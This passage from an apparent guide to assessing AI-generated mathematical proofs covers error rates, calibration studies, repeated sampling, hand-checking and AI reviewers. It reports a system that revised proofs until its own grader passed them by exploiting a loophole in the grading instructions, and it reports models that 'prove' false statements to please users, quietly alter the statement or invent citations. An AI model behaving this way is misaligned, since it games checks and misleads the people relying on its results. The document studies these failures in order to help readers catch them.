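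The third assumption is that nobody corrects errors. If a system finds and repairs 93% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.07%, and a 1,000-step proof has about a 50% chance of being right. If it repairs 99% of them, the chance is about 90%. This is how agents that draft, check and revise can produce long, correct proofs from unreliable steps.

There is some evidence from outside mathematics that a model's errors are not independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on software tasks, and the model completed 94.9% of them when they were given one at a time. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20 tasks, but it completed 72.7%. Part of that gap arises because a chain could pass without passing every intermediate check, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

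A system can only repair errors it notices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it and sometimes make it worse, though they do better when they can correct it against an outside check. Dekoninck and colleagues let models criticize and revise their attempts to prove false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 14% to 35%, but GLM 5.1's hardly moved. The models mostly tried to patch the bad proof instead of rejecting the statement.

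A tester can measure a system's accuracy without settling these questions, by marking whole proofs. If a system gets 70% of its 1,000-step proofs right, that result already includes the effects of its accuracy on each step, the clustering of its errors and its ability to repair them. Kontorovich also accepts that models may learn to sustain much longer chains of reasoning, and doubts only that this would be enough.

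### An accepted test that can be wrong

People already rely on the Miller–Rabin test, a mathematical procedure with a known chance of error. It checks whether a large number n is prime without looking for its factors. In the simplest case, n − 1 is twice an odd number d. The tester picks a random number a below n, divides a^d by n and takes the remainder. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1 or n − 1, so any other remainder proves that n is not prime, and a is then called a witness. With n = 15 and a = 2, d is 7, and dividing 2^7 = 128 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 is not prime.

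Michael Rabin proved that if n is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, so n passes one round of the test with probability at most 1/4 and k rounds with probability at most 4^−k. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a trillion. The test has a false-alarm rate of zero and a catch rate of at least 1 − 4^−k. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime, so if a random one passes 20 rounds, the odds that it is prime are more than a billion to one.

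Mathematicians don't count passing the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime. They use such probable primes for encryption, but they require a deductive proof before adding a number to the list of the largest known primes. Fallis (2002) argued in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* that the wish to avoid error can't explain this requirement. One can prove that n is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 up to its square root, but this takes so many more calculations that making a mistake in one of them may be more likely than a composite number passing the Miller–Rabin test.

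Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replied that a proof should convince an expert who considers only the steps in it. A list of 20 numbers that aren't witnesses doesn't meet this standard, because the reader has to trust that the tester picked them at random and didn't leave out any witnesses. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disputed this with some reason, since a suspicious reader can rerun the test with fresh random numbers. Hamami (2022), in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, offers a different reason for the distinction: believing a number is prime on these grounds is like believing that one's lottery ticket will lose. The belief is almost certainly true, but many people would hesitate to call it knowledge.

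Fallis's position is stronger for a reader who only wants to know whether to rely on a result. Easwaran largely agrees, since he says the defect matters to mathematicians as members of a community, not as individuals deciding what to believe. If a small enough chance of error is acceptable for encryption, it can be acceptable for other uses too.

A model's measured accuracy, however, is much weaker evidence than a Miller–Rabin result. Rabin's bound is a theorem about every composite number, because the randomness lies in the tester's choice of a. A model's error rate is an average over a sample of problems, so a model that is wrong 5% of the time may be wrong almost every time on certain problems, and the user can't tell whether a new problem is one of them.

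Repetition therefore helps less with a model. Three rounds of Miller–Rabin cut the chance of a missed error from 1/4 to 1/64, but asking a model the same question three times may produce the same mistake each time. On the question about directed graphs, 90% of all attempts by several different models gave the same wrong answer of 2/5.

### From the test to the next problem

A model's error rate on a test may not apply to a user whose problems differ from those in the test. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and four fifths of the test problems are easy. Its measured error rate is 7.6%, but a user with only hard problems faces 30%. The tester can report separate rates for different fields and levels of difficulty, so that the user can pick the closest match. If nothing in the test is close, the measured rate is only a rough guide.

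MathArena provides some evidence that results carry over to similar problems. A model almost always does about equally well on problem sets from before and after its release. Across 28 models, scores on MathArena's final-answer questions also correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems written by experts. The two tests therefore rank models in nearly the same order, though a model's error rate may differ between them.

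Models also change, sometimes without much notice, and an accuracy measurement applies only to the version tested. A new version is usually better, but a user who depends on the model should check, for example by keeping 50 problems private and rerunning them after each update. If the error rate was 5% and has not changed, seven or more errors would occur only about 1% of the time.

Selection is a harder problem. People mostly see the proofs that a model claims to have found, and most of these can be wrong even if the model rarely claims a false proof. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems, solves 10, and claims a false proof for 2% of the rest. It then has about 20 wrong proofs and 10 correct ones, so about two thirds of its claimed proofs are wrong. Estimating how reliable such results are requires testing the whole process, including the choice of problems and any checks before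 release.

### Whether past reliability is enough

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that no test record, however good, can assure us that a model will keep working. Their argument comes from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same answers as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number, and different answers after that. A model that has learned quus will pass every test of addition that stays below that number. The difference could also depend on context, so that a model gives 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. No finite number of tests can rule out every such difference.

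One could object that the same is true of people. Tanswell and Berg reply that mathematicians share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way. They consider language models more like an alien intelligence, and think the models already respond in strange and unpredictable ways. For this reason, they say their argument is a specific worry about models rather than a general scepticism about knowledge.

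They are right that a test can't exclude rare failures. The 3/n rule only limits how common they could be, and 300 clean results are compatible with one failure in 1,000 uses. But estimating the failure rate doesn't require the model to have the same concept of addition as its users. Failures on the kinds of problems sampled will turn up in the test about as often as they do in use, though the measured rate doesn't cover failures on other kinds, such as proofs far longer than any in the test. So for practical purposes this is the earlier objection about unfamiliar problems, and it has the same remedy. Much of the evidence that models behave erratically is also dated, because it comes from GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

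Tanswell and Berg concede that a user could be "almost completely certain" that a model had got things right. They deny that this would be mathematical justification, and compare it to a result from the Miller–Rabin probabilistic primality test. Someone who wants a proof in the full sense may agree with them, but someone deciding whether to use a theorem can accept their point about justification and still go by the model's error rate.

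Their other argument, which matters more in practice, is that people are bad at checking work that is nearly always right, because attention lapses when errors are rare, so human checking may get worse as models improve. They offer no measurements, but a tester could measure this by slipping proofs with known errors into a referee's pile and counting how many errors the referee finds.

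## Using the model's own stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes much less work than measuring its accuracy, which can require hundreds of marked problems. If the model replies 90%, a user would like to infer that nine in ten such answers are right. Whether that inference is safe depends partly on whether the 90% refers to the chance that the model will solve a problem it hasn't started or the chance that a finished proof is correct.

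A model can be bad at predicting whether it will solve a problem and still produce trustworthy proofs. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of solving each of 100 open problems, then solves 10, produces no proof for 88 and offers wrong proofs for the other 2. Its forecasts were far too high, but 10 of the 12 proofs it offered (83%) are correct. Another model might correctly predict that it will solve half of 100 problems but offer wrong proofs for the rest, so that half of its proofs are wrong.

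### Forecasts for 100 conjectures

The most direct test of such forecasts on research mathematics is *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, including Kontorovich (2026). In August 2026 they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. Half were to be obscure and half fairly well known, and the model was to choose only conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. It gave a probability of settling each one. The same model family then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies for research and review.

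An audit removed 13 conjectures. Eight had already been solved, two of them by the model while it was compiling the list. Five were badly stated, including two that the model had settled only by exploiting the wording. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
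|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The gap is too large to be bad luck, since the 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. For example, it reduced the conjecture it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

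But the model didn't claim to have solved the 75 conjectures that stayed open (other people settled the remaining three). So the study shows that the forecasts were too high, not that the model's finished proofs are usually wrong.

The way the model chose the conjectures probably widened the gap. Any forecaster overrates some problems and underrates others, and a list of everything rated above 50% will contain a disproportionate share of the overrated ones. Forecasts for problems that a mathematician brings to the model may be less inflated, but we can't tell from this study.

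### Good ranking, bad probabilities

Khaitan and colleagues scored the forecasts in three ways. The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the model solved the conjecture and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 85% contributes 0.02 if the model succeeds and 0.72 if it fails. The model's score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

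The expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into bands and averages the gap between forecast and result:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of forecasts in the band) × |mean forecast − share solved|

For the table above this comes to 0.513, so the forecasts were about 51 percentage points too high on average.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the forecasts and looks only at their order. It considers every pair made up of one solved and one unsolved conjecture:

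AUROC = (pairs in which the solved one had the higher forecast + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The model scored 0.714 across the 702 pairs that match one of the 9 solved conjectures with one of the 78 unsolved ones.

Forecasts can rank problems well and still be far too high. Dividing all the model's forecasts by six would leave their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but it would cut the calibration error to about 0.06. By contrast, someone who said 10% for every conjecture would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.093, but an AUROC of 0.5, so their forecasts would be no help in deciding what to work on.

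The model's ranking might have helped. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the conjectures it rated highest.

The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links in an analysis of the 92 conjectures that had still been open, and the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). The model solved only one of the 50 better-known conjectures, and its forecast for that one was 50%, the lowest allowed. The model may also have worked harder on the problems it rated highly, which would make the ranking look better than it was.

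### Correcting a stated probability

Recalibration means replacing a model's stated probability with its actual success rate when it stated that probability. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gives a new conjecture 85%, the table suggests reading this as 3 in 8, or 37.5%.

But eight cases are very few. By Wilson's formula, three successes in eight are compatible with a true rate from 14% to 69%. One more success would have made the corrected figure 50%, and one fewer would have made it 25%. Two of the five failures also came from the same question, asked once about pentagons and once about hexagons.

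Eight cases are enough to reject the model's own figure. If its true success rate in this band were 82.5%, it would solve three or fewer out of eight less than 1% of the time. But eight cases are too few to estimate the true rate well. Estimating it to within ten points either way would take about 90 forecasts in that band alone. Merging bands helps a little. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, a rate of 24%, with an interval from 10% to 47%.

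The correction also applies only to this model and to conjectures chosen in this way. People who use a model regularly can make their own table by writing down each stated probability and, later, whether the answer was right.

### Confidence in finished work

There is less evidence about confidence in finished proofs. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Each model stated its confidence while writing a proof, and an AI verifier then accepted or rejected the proof. The verifier accepted between 12% and 18% of the proofs by GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how much reasoning effort the model was set to use. The calibration error was between 4 and 12 percentage points. (This version squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more.)

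That is far better than the 51 points in the conjecture study, and the model's confidence may well be more accurate for finished proofs than for its chances of success. But the comparison is loose because the model didn't pick these theorems and the verifier's acceptance isn't the same as correctness.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration errors, at about 2 points, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model could get this result by giving low confidence to nearly every proof. The low error therefore doesn't show that Opus's stated confidence separated its good proofs from its bad ones.

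Stated confidence is little help in deciding which answers to check when a model is almost always confident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering outside mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers got 90% or more, so a user who corrected for the average overconfidence would still have little idea which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models from 2025, found that stated confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. If that is still true, stated confidence will be most inflated on hard problems.

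When a model's stated confidence in a proof is at least 90%, the user should start from the model's measured accuracy on similar problems and adjust for how much more often correct proofs receive that rating than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of the model's proofs are correct, and its stated confidence is at least 90% for 96% of the correct proofs and 80% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the rating raises the probability that the proof is correct from 70% to only about 74%.

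A model's confidence may be more useful stated in plain words than as a percentage. On the August set of MathArena's final-answer questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers, and Dekoninck and colleagues report that it presented all 13 as guesses. That is encouraging, but 13 cases are too few to rule out that it would present a fifth of its wrong answers without a warning. The warning is also less useful if the model labels many correct answers as guesses.

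### Agreement among repeated attempts

A user can also put the same question to a model several times, in separate sessions, and see whether the answers agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this on three mid-sized open models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. On mathematics questions with definite answers, the confidence stated in a single attempt had an AUROC of 0.71, and agreement among eight attempts had 0.79. Combining the two worked better still:

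score = ½ × (share of attempts that gave the most common answer) + ½ × (mean confidence stated in those attempts)

With two attempts, this score had an AUROC of 0.84, and with eight it had 0.88. Two attempts that give the same answer, one with 80% confidence and the other with 90%, score 0.925, while two that give different answers, both with 90% confidence, score 0.70. The scores are for ranking answers and aren't probabilities.

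Agreement between a model's repeated attempts is evidence of correctness only because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and a second attempt repeats a correct answer 90% of the time. If a second attempt repeats a wrong answer only 10% of the time, a match has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that the answer is correct to 95%. If it repeats a wrong answer half of the time, a match raises the probability to 81%. If wrong answers recur as often as correct ones, a match leaves the probability at 70%.

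When a model gets the same problem wrong twice, it often gives the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested models that can answer either directly or after a written chain of reasoning. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. Reasoning increased the rate in all ten comparisons. It also made the models more accurate, but repeating a question was less likely to expose the errors that remained.

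Rewording the question and checking whether the answer changes may not help much either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) cites a study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which the models were right about 90% of the time. In 60% of their errors, the consistency score across different wordings was at least 0.8 out of 1. Even if every correct answer scored that high, such a score would raise the probability that an answer is right only from 90% to about 94%, because its likelihood ratio would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

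Having a colleague run the same model doesn't help either. For several science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), everyone who ran the question got the same wrong answer. Mistakes recur like this when something leads every attempt to the same error, such as a tempting shortcut or a false result in the literature, like the refuted theorem from 1996 that GPT-6.1 Sol relied on.

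A model's confidence in a proof is riskiest to trust when the model has kept revising the proof until its own grader accepted it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that did this on 30 olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, the system's internal grader gave the final proof full marks in five separate checks, yet most of the proofs were completely wrong. The proofs exploited a loophole in the grading instructions, so all five checks missed the same flaws.

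Their remedy is to take a lemma that the proof depends on and give it to fresh sessions that haven't seen the proof. One session tries to prove the lemma and another tries to prove its negation. A user can do this by hand. If both sessions produce a proof, at least one is wrong, and the user knows which statement to examine.

### Agreeing with the user

A request to prove a theorem suggests that the user thinks it is true, and models tend to go along with this, a tendency called sycophancy. It was behind many of the false proofs in the BrokenMath test. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, "proved" more than half of the false statements when asked to. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to prove the opposite of each one, it tried to do so in 98% of cases. If a model will try to prove either a statement or its opposite on request, its attempt is very weak evidence that the statement is true.

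When Petrov and colleagues took 16 responses from a model and kept the one with the highest stated confidence, the share of false proofs hardly changed. They had more success telling the model to check the statement before trying to prove it, which cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 70% to about 36%. It also makes sense to check a model's own conjecture in a new session. When they made a false theorem look like the model's own earlier suggestion, the weaker models became more likely to "prove" it, by up to 16 percentage points. GPT-5 was largely unaffected.

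The best new models rarely claim to have proved a false statement, but others still do badly. MathArena scores responses to false statements from zero to three. A response gets zero points for claiming a proof, one for quietly changing the statement, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, and three for calling the statement false. A model that always gave up would score 66.7%. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8%.

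If a model quietly changes the statement it was asked to prove, the user can easily miss it, because the proof may be correct and the model's confidence in it justified. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models sometimes add an assumption or reinterpret a term and call this "standard". Before giving any weight to a model's confidence, the user should compare the statement it proved with the one they asked about, word for word.

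## Checking computations, examples and proofs by hand

Examining a result usually gives better evidence than looking up the model's record or asking how confident it is, but it can take anywhere from a minute to several days of a specialist's time. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, since a result that fails one doesn't need the others.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

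27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Euler conjectured that a fifth power cannot be the sum of two, three or four positive fifth powers. The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ disproves this, and anyone can confirm it by calculating that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. This check catches practically every wrong answer and rejects no correct ones, so the reliability of the source hardly matters.

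The arithmetic has to be exact, though. In an episode of *The Simpsons*, Homer writes 3987^12 + 4365^12 = 4472^12 on a blackboard, which would refute Fermat's last theorem. A calculator that shows ten digits gives 6.397665635 × 10^43 for both sides. But 3987 and 4365 are multiples of 3 and 4472 isn't, so the two sides can't be equal.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude is just as explicit. It is a map that takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three others:

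first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must have a Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, that is the same nonzero number everywhere. This guarantees that close to any point, the map sends different points to different places. The map must also send two points that are farther apart to the same place, so it has no inverse.

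The second property takes a few minutes to check by hand. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The outputs are then

first output = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

second output = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third output = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

so the two points do land in the same place.

The determinant takes more work to check, because it has to equal −2 at every point. A computer algebra program can multiply it out and show that every term containing x, y or z cancels. *Jacobian conjecture solution* (2026) does this in a few lines of Mathematica. One can also calculate the determinant exactly at a random point, with each coordinate drawn from a million whole numbers. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it weren't always −2, the chance of getting −2 at such a point would be at most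 18 in a million, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. As with the Miller–Rabin test, a few random trials that all give the expected result leave almost no doubt.

Finding the map was much harder. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, it is easy to find a map with either property alone but hard to find one with both. Terence Tao calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each). A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

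Alpöge posted the map on a Sunday afternoon. By the time Kevin Buzzard woke in London the next morning, other people had verified it, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, then checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that the entries of the determinant are the map's derivatives, that the determinant is always −2 and that three different points have the same image. They also extended it to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

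Their proof doesn't cover the two-variable case. Liu notes that this is the case experts mostly care about, and it is still open. Even a perfectly verified counterexample refutes only the version of a conjecture it applies to.

A claimed proof of the two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder proofs are to check. In 2004 a colleague of the mathematician Carolyn Dean spent about 100 hours checking every detail of her proof and announced that it was correct. As of January 2006, Dean was still trying to repair a flaw in it, according to a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*.

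### Repeating a computation

Most numerical results have no such shortcut, so someone has to redo the calculation. A different method is best, because a second run of the same program will repeat any mistake in it. Comparing two methods exposed the missing term in Brent's analysis. Using different software also helps. In *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM*, Antonov ran the algebra through two separate programs and compared their answers.

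Sienicki and Sienicki report that one reviewer of OpenAI's August results recalculated a constant in the first result and got ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.6044, which agreed with the manuscript. That is good evidence for the constant, but the reviewer didn't rederive all the estimates the theorem depends on.

Readers can't repeat an unpublished calculation. In November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They included about 600,000 lines of Lean code, but when Liu described the proof later that month, they had not released its numerical part.

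Rounding can also cause errors, since most programs keep only about 16 digits of each number. Exact fractions avoid the problem when every number in the calculation is a fraction. For other numbers, interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and carries both through the calculation. For example, √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, and √3 lies between 1.732 and 1.733, so their sum lies between 3.146 and 3.148. Since π is less than 3.142, this proves that √2 + √3 is greater than π. But interval arithmetic doesn't protect against using the wrong formula.

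Catching a wrong formula requires reading the code as well as its output. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for students, the MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) recommends running serious computations oneself in a program such as Mathematica or Sage. A model can write the code, but Etingof suggests asking it to add detailed comments on what each part does, so the code is easier to check. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) gives AI-written code the same sanity checks as his own code and no more.

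That seems enough for exploring examples. If a theorem depends on the computation, the reader should also run the code on cases with known answers. If a program searches for counterexamples and finds none, for instance, the reader can change the condition so that a known case counts as a counterexample, and see whether the program reports it.

### Limiting cases and units

A limiting case is an extreme or special case in which one already knows the answer. Suppose a model calculates that a bucket holds 23.6 litres. The bucket is 30 cm deep, with a radius of 10 cm at the bottom and 20 cm at the top. The model multiplied the depth h by the average area of the two ends:

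volume = h × (πr² + πR²) / 2

Here r is the bottom radius and R is the top radius. The figure looks plausible, and the units are right, since a length times an area is a volume. If the two radii are equal, the bucket is a cylinder, and the formula gives the correct volume. But if the bottom radius shrinks to zero, the bucket becomes a cone. A cone holds a third as much as a cylinder of the same height and radius, and the formula gives half. The correct formula is

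volume = πh(r² + rR + R²) / 3

which gives 22.0 litres, so the model's figure was 7% too high.

A wrong formula can pass both tests. With 2r² + R² in brackets, the formula would still be right for the cylinder and the cone, but it would give 18.8 litres for this bucket and 28.3 litres for the same bucket upside down. Each test rules out some mistakes, so a formula that passes several different tests is more likely to be right.

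Similar tests work on research mathematics. One problem in First Proof's second round concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes, and one AI submission stated two false inequalities on its first page. Abouzaid and colleagues quote a referee who noticed that enlarging both boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Doubling the boxes, for example, multiplies the left sides by 16 and the right sides by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

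### Reading a proof

It helps to check that a proof proves the right statement before reading it in detail. Another submission on the same problem proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A different problem asked whether a certain kind of structure exists. It does, but one system tried to prove that it doesn't, and most of its submission verified an extra assumption that it didn't need.

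The next step is to test the lemmas on small cases. Testing only the theorem isn't enough, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof, as in the example about four consecutive numbers. In First Proof, referees found an explicit counterexample to a lemma that one system's whole argument relied on. Etingof advises asking the model to work out an example separately from the general proof, because the example is easier to check.

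Checking small cases can refute a lemma but rarely proves one. If these checks would expose half of all wrong lemmas, passing them doubles the odds that a lemma is correct.

The reader then needs to look up each cited theorem. First Proof's referees flagged citations that were wrong, invented or didn't support the claim in at least 12 of the 39 submissions. One system attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the system had to prove. On another problem, the same system cited a lemma that wasn't in the sources it gave, and even a slightly weaker version of that lemma was an open conjecture.

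A cited theorem may exist but not apply. One submission applied Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands, which concerns maps that preserve lengths, to a problem about maps that change them. Another cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. The proof had to rule out exceptions, so the error was fatal, and Abouzaid and colleagues say it would be hard for a non-expert to spot.

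Etingof warns that models often can't get past paywalls and may guess what a paper contains from its abstract. The reader should therefore find the exact theorem in the source and check that all its conditions hold where the proof applies it.

Much of the remaining effort should go to steps that the proof calls "standard", "immediate" or "routine". *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, by Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva, describes five results in an area of analysis for which GPT-5.5 Pro produced the proofs. Four were essentially correct, but the model sometimes called a step immediate when it still needed checking. It also misattributed a theorem and cited some results imprecisely. The fifth proof had the right overall plan, but the Acuavivas had to reorganize it and write out parts that the model had only indicated.

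It helps to work out what makes the problem hard and then find where the proof deals with that difficulty. One First Proof submission contained no mathematical errors until the end, where it relied on an unjustified claim. Someone who judged it by a few early pages would have been misled.

Checking by hand takes a lot of time. First Proof had 30 experts meet for two days to referee 39 submissions of at most 12 pages each. If all of them worked both days, each submission took an average of about a day and a half of expert time. The Acuavivas found that producing plausible arguments was much easier than confirming that every step was correct.

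Pixton describes a proof with four main steps. The first contained a small observation that was new to him, and the other three relied on very believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand and fix those three steps before finding a better argument to replace them all. He now thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

For that reason, Pixton may not try to verify a long AI proof at all, especially if it answers only a side question. For material that goes into a paper, Etingof tells students to check AI output in full detail, rewrite it in their own way and be able to explain every part on the spot. This doesn't conflict with Pixton's approach, because someone who doesn't need a result can leave it unchecked as long as they don't rely on it later. Both guides reflect the time they were written, and Etingof, writing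 in May 2026, expected the advice to go out of date "in no time".

### How well people catch errors

Experiments on short proofs suggest that mathematicians are good at spotting clear mistakes but often disagree about gaps. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six short arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students. Unlike the students, the mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, but they disagreed about the other three and split six to six on one.

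That argument, which involved the number e, relied on unstated facts from calculus. One mathematician thought it was "probably valid" but worried about how many hidden assumptions it contained. Inglis and Alcock also tracked the readers' eye movements. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. This left the mathematicians more time for the words between the formulas, which contain most of the logic.

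*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found similar disagreement in a larger study, in which 109 research mathematicians judged a single calculus proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that they had a different standard for what a proof may leave out, rather than having missed the problem.

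The disagreement may be mostly about unusual cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. First Proof's referees often agreed too. On the third problem, for example, everyone who refereed a given submission made the same recommendation. (They worked at the same meeting and could ask one another for clarification, so their opinions weren't fully independent.)

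Who readers think wrote a proof may also affect how they judge it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the arguments were attributed to mathematicians or to students. Someone who knows that a model wrote a proof may likewise judge it too harshly or too leniently.

It is therefore better to ask a colleague whether any step of a proof is false, and whether anything is missing that they couldn't supply, than to ask whether the proof is valid.

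None of these experiments measured how often specialists catch a fatal error in a long research proof. The mistaken verdict on Dean's proof and the serious errors in papers that Bergman reviewed show that they don't always catch one. Suppose a specialist's careful reading catches 80% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones. If the specialist finds nothing wrong, the odds that the proof is correct rise by a factor of 4.75, which raises an initial estimate from 70% to 92%. Those rates are guesses, but anyone who puts much more weight on a single reading needs a reason to think it catches more of the wrong proofs.

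### Checking an objection

A reader who finds an error should check it against the original paper before reporting it. The objection that Sienicki and Sienicki had to withdraw concerned a proof about repeated games. A lemma in the proof has a condition on the average chance of failing in one of the remaining rounds, given success in certain others. This average must exceed a threshold δ:

average of P(not Wᵢ | W_D) > δ

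In the manuscript, a bar over Wᵢ stands for "not". This was the bar that the PDF extraction lost.

The change can reverse whether the condition holds. If the average chance of success is 90% and the threshold is 20%, the real condition fails, because 10% is less than 20%, but the altered one holds. The auditors found the problem only when they looked at the typeset manuscript.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend checking the original source especially when an objection depends on a sign, a complement (the "not" in this example), an index or a hypothesis. Exponents can also be misread. If the software loses the superscript formatting, Mersenne's 2^67 − 1 becomes 267 − 1, which is 266 and obviously not prime. An AI reviewer that works from extracted text can make the same mistake, so its objections need this check too.

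## Using a second AI system as reviewer

An AI reviewer can check a proof much faster than a specialist. Liu estimates that OSVerify, the system that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, takes one to five hours to check a proof or a paper. A reader can therefore run an AI review on almost any result before asking a specialist. How much a report of no errors should raise the reader's confidence depends mostly on the share of wrong proofs the reviewer catches.

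### Judges, votes and proposed errors

The simplest AI reviewer is a single model that receives the problem and the proof and answers "pass" or "reject". Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. The answer can vary randomly between runs.

Voting reduces that randomness by running the same judge many times, say 16, and counting the rejections. The user chooses how many rejections are enough to reject a proof. A threshold of one catches more wrong proofs but also throws out more correct ones, and a threshold of 16 does the opposite.

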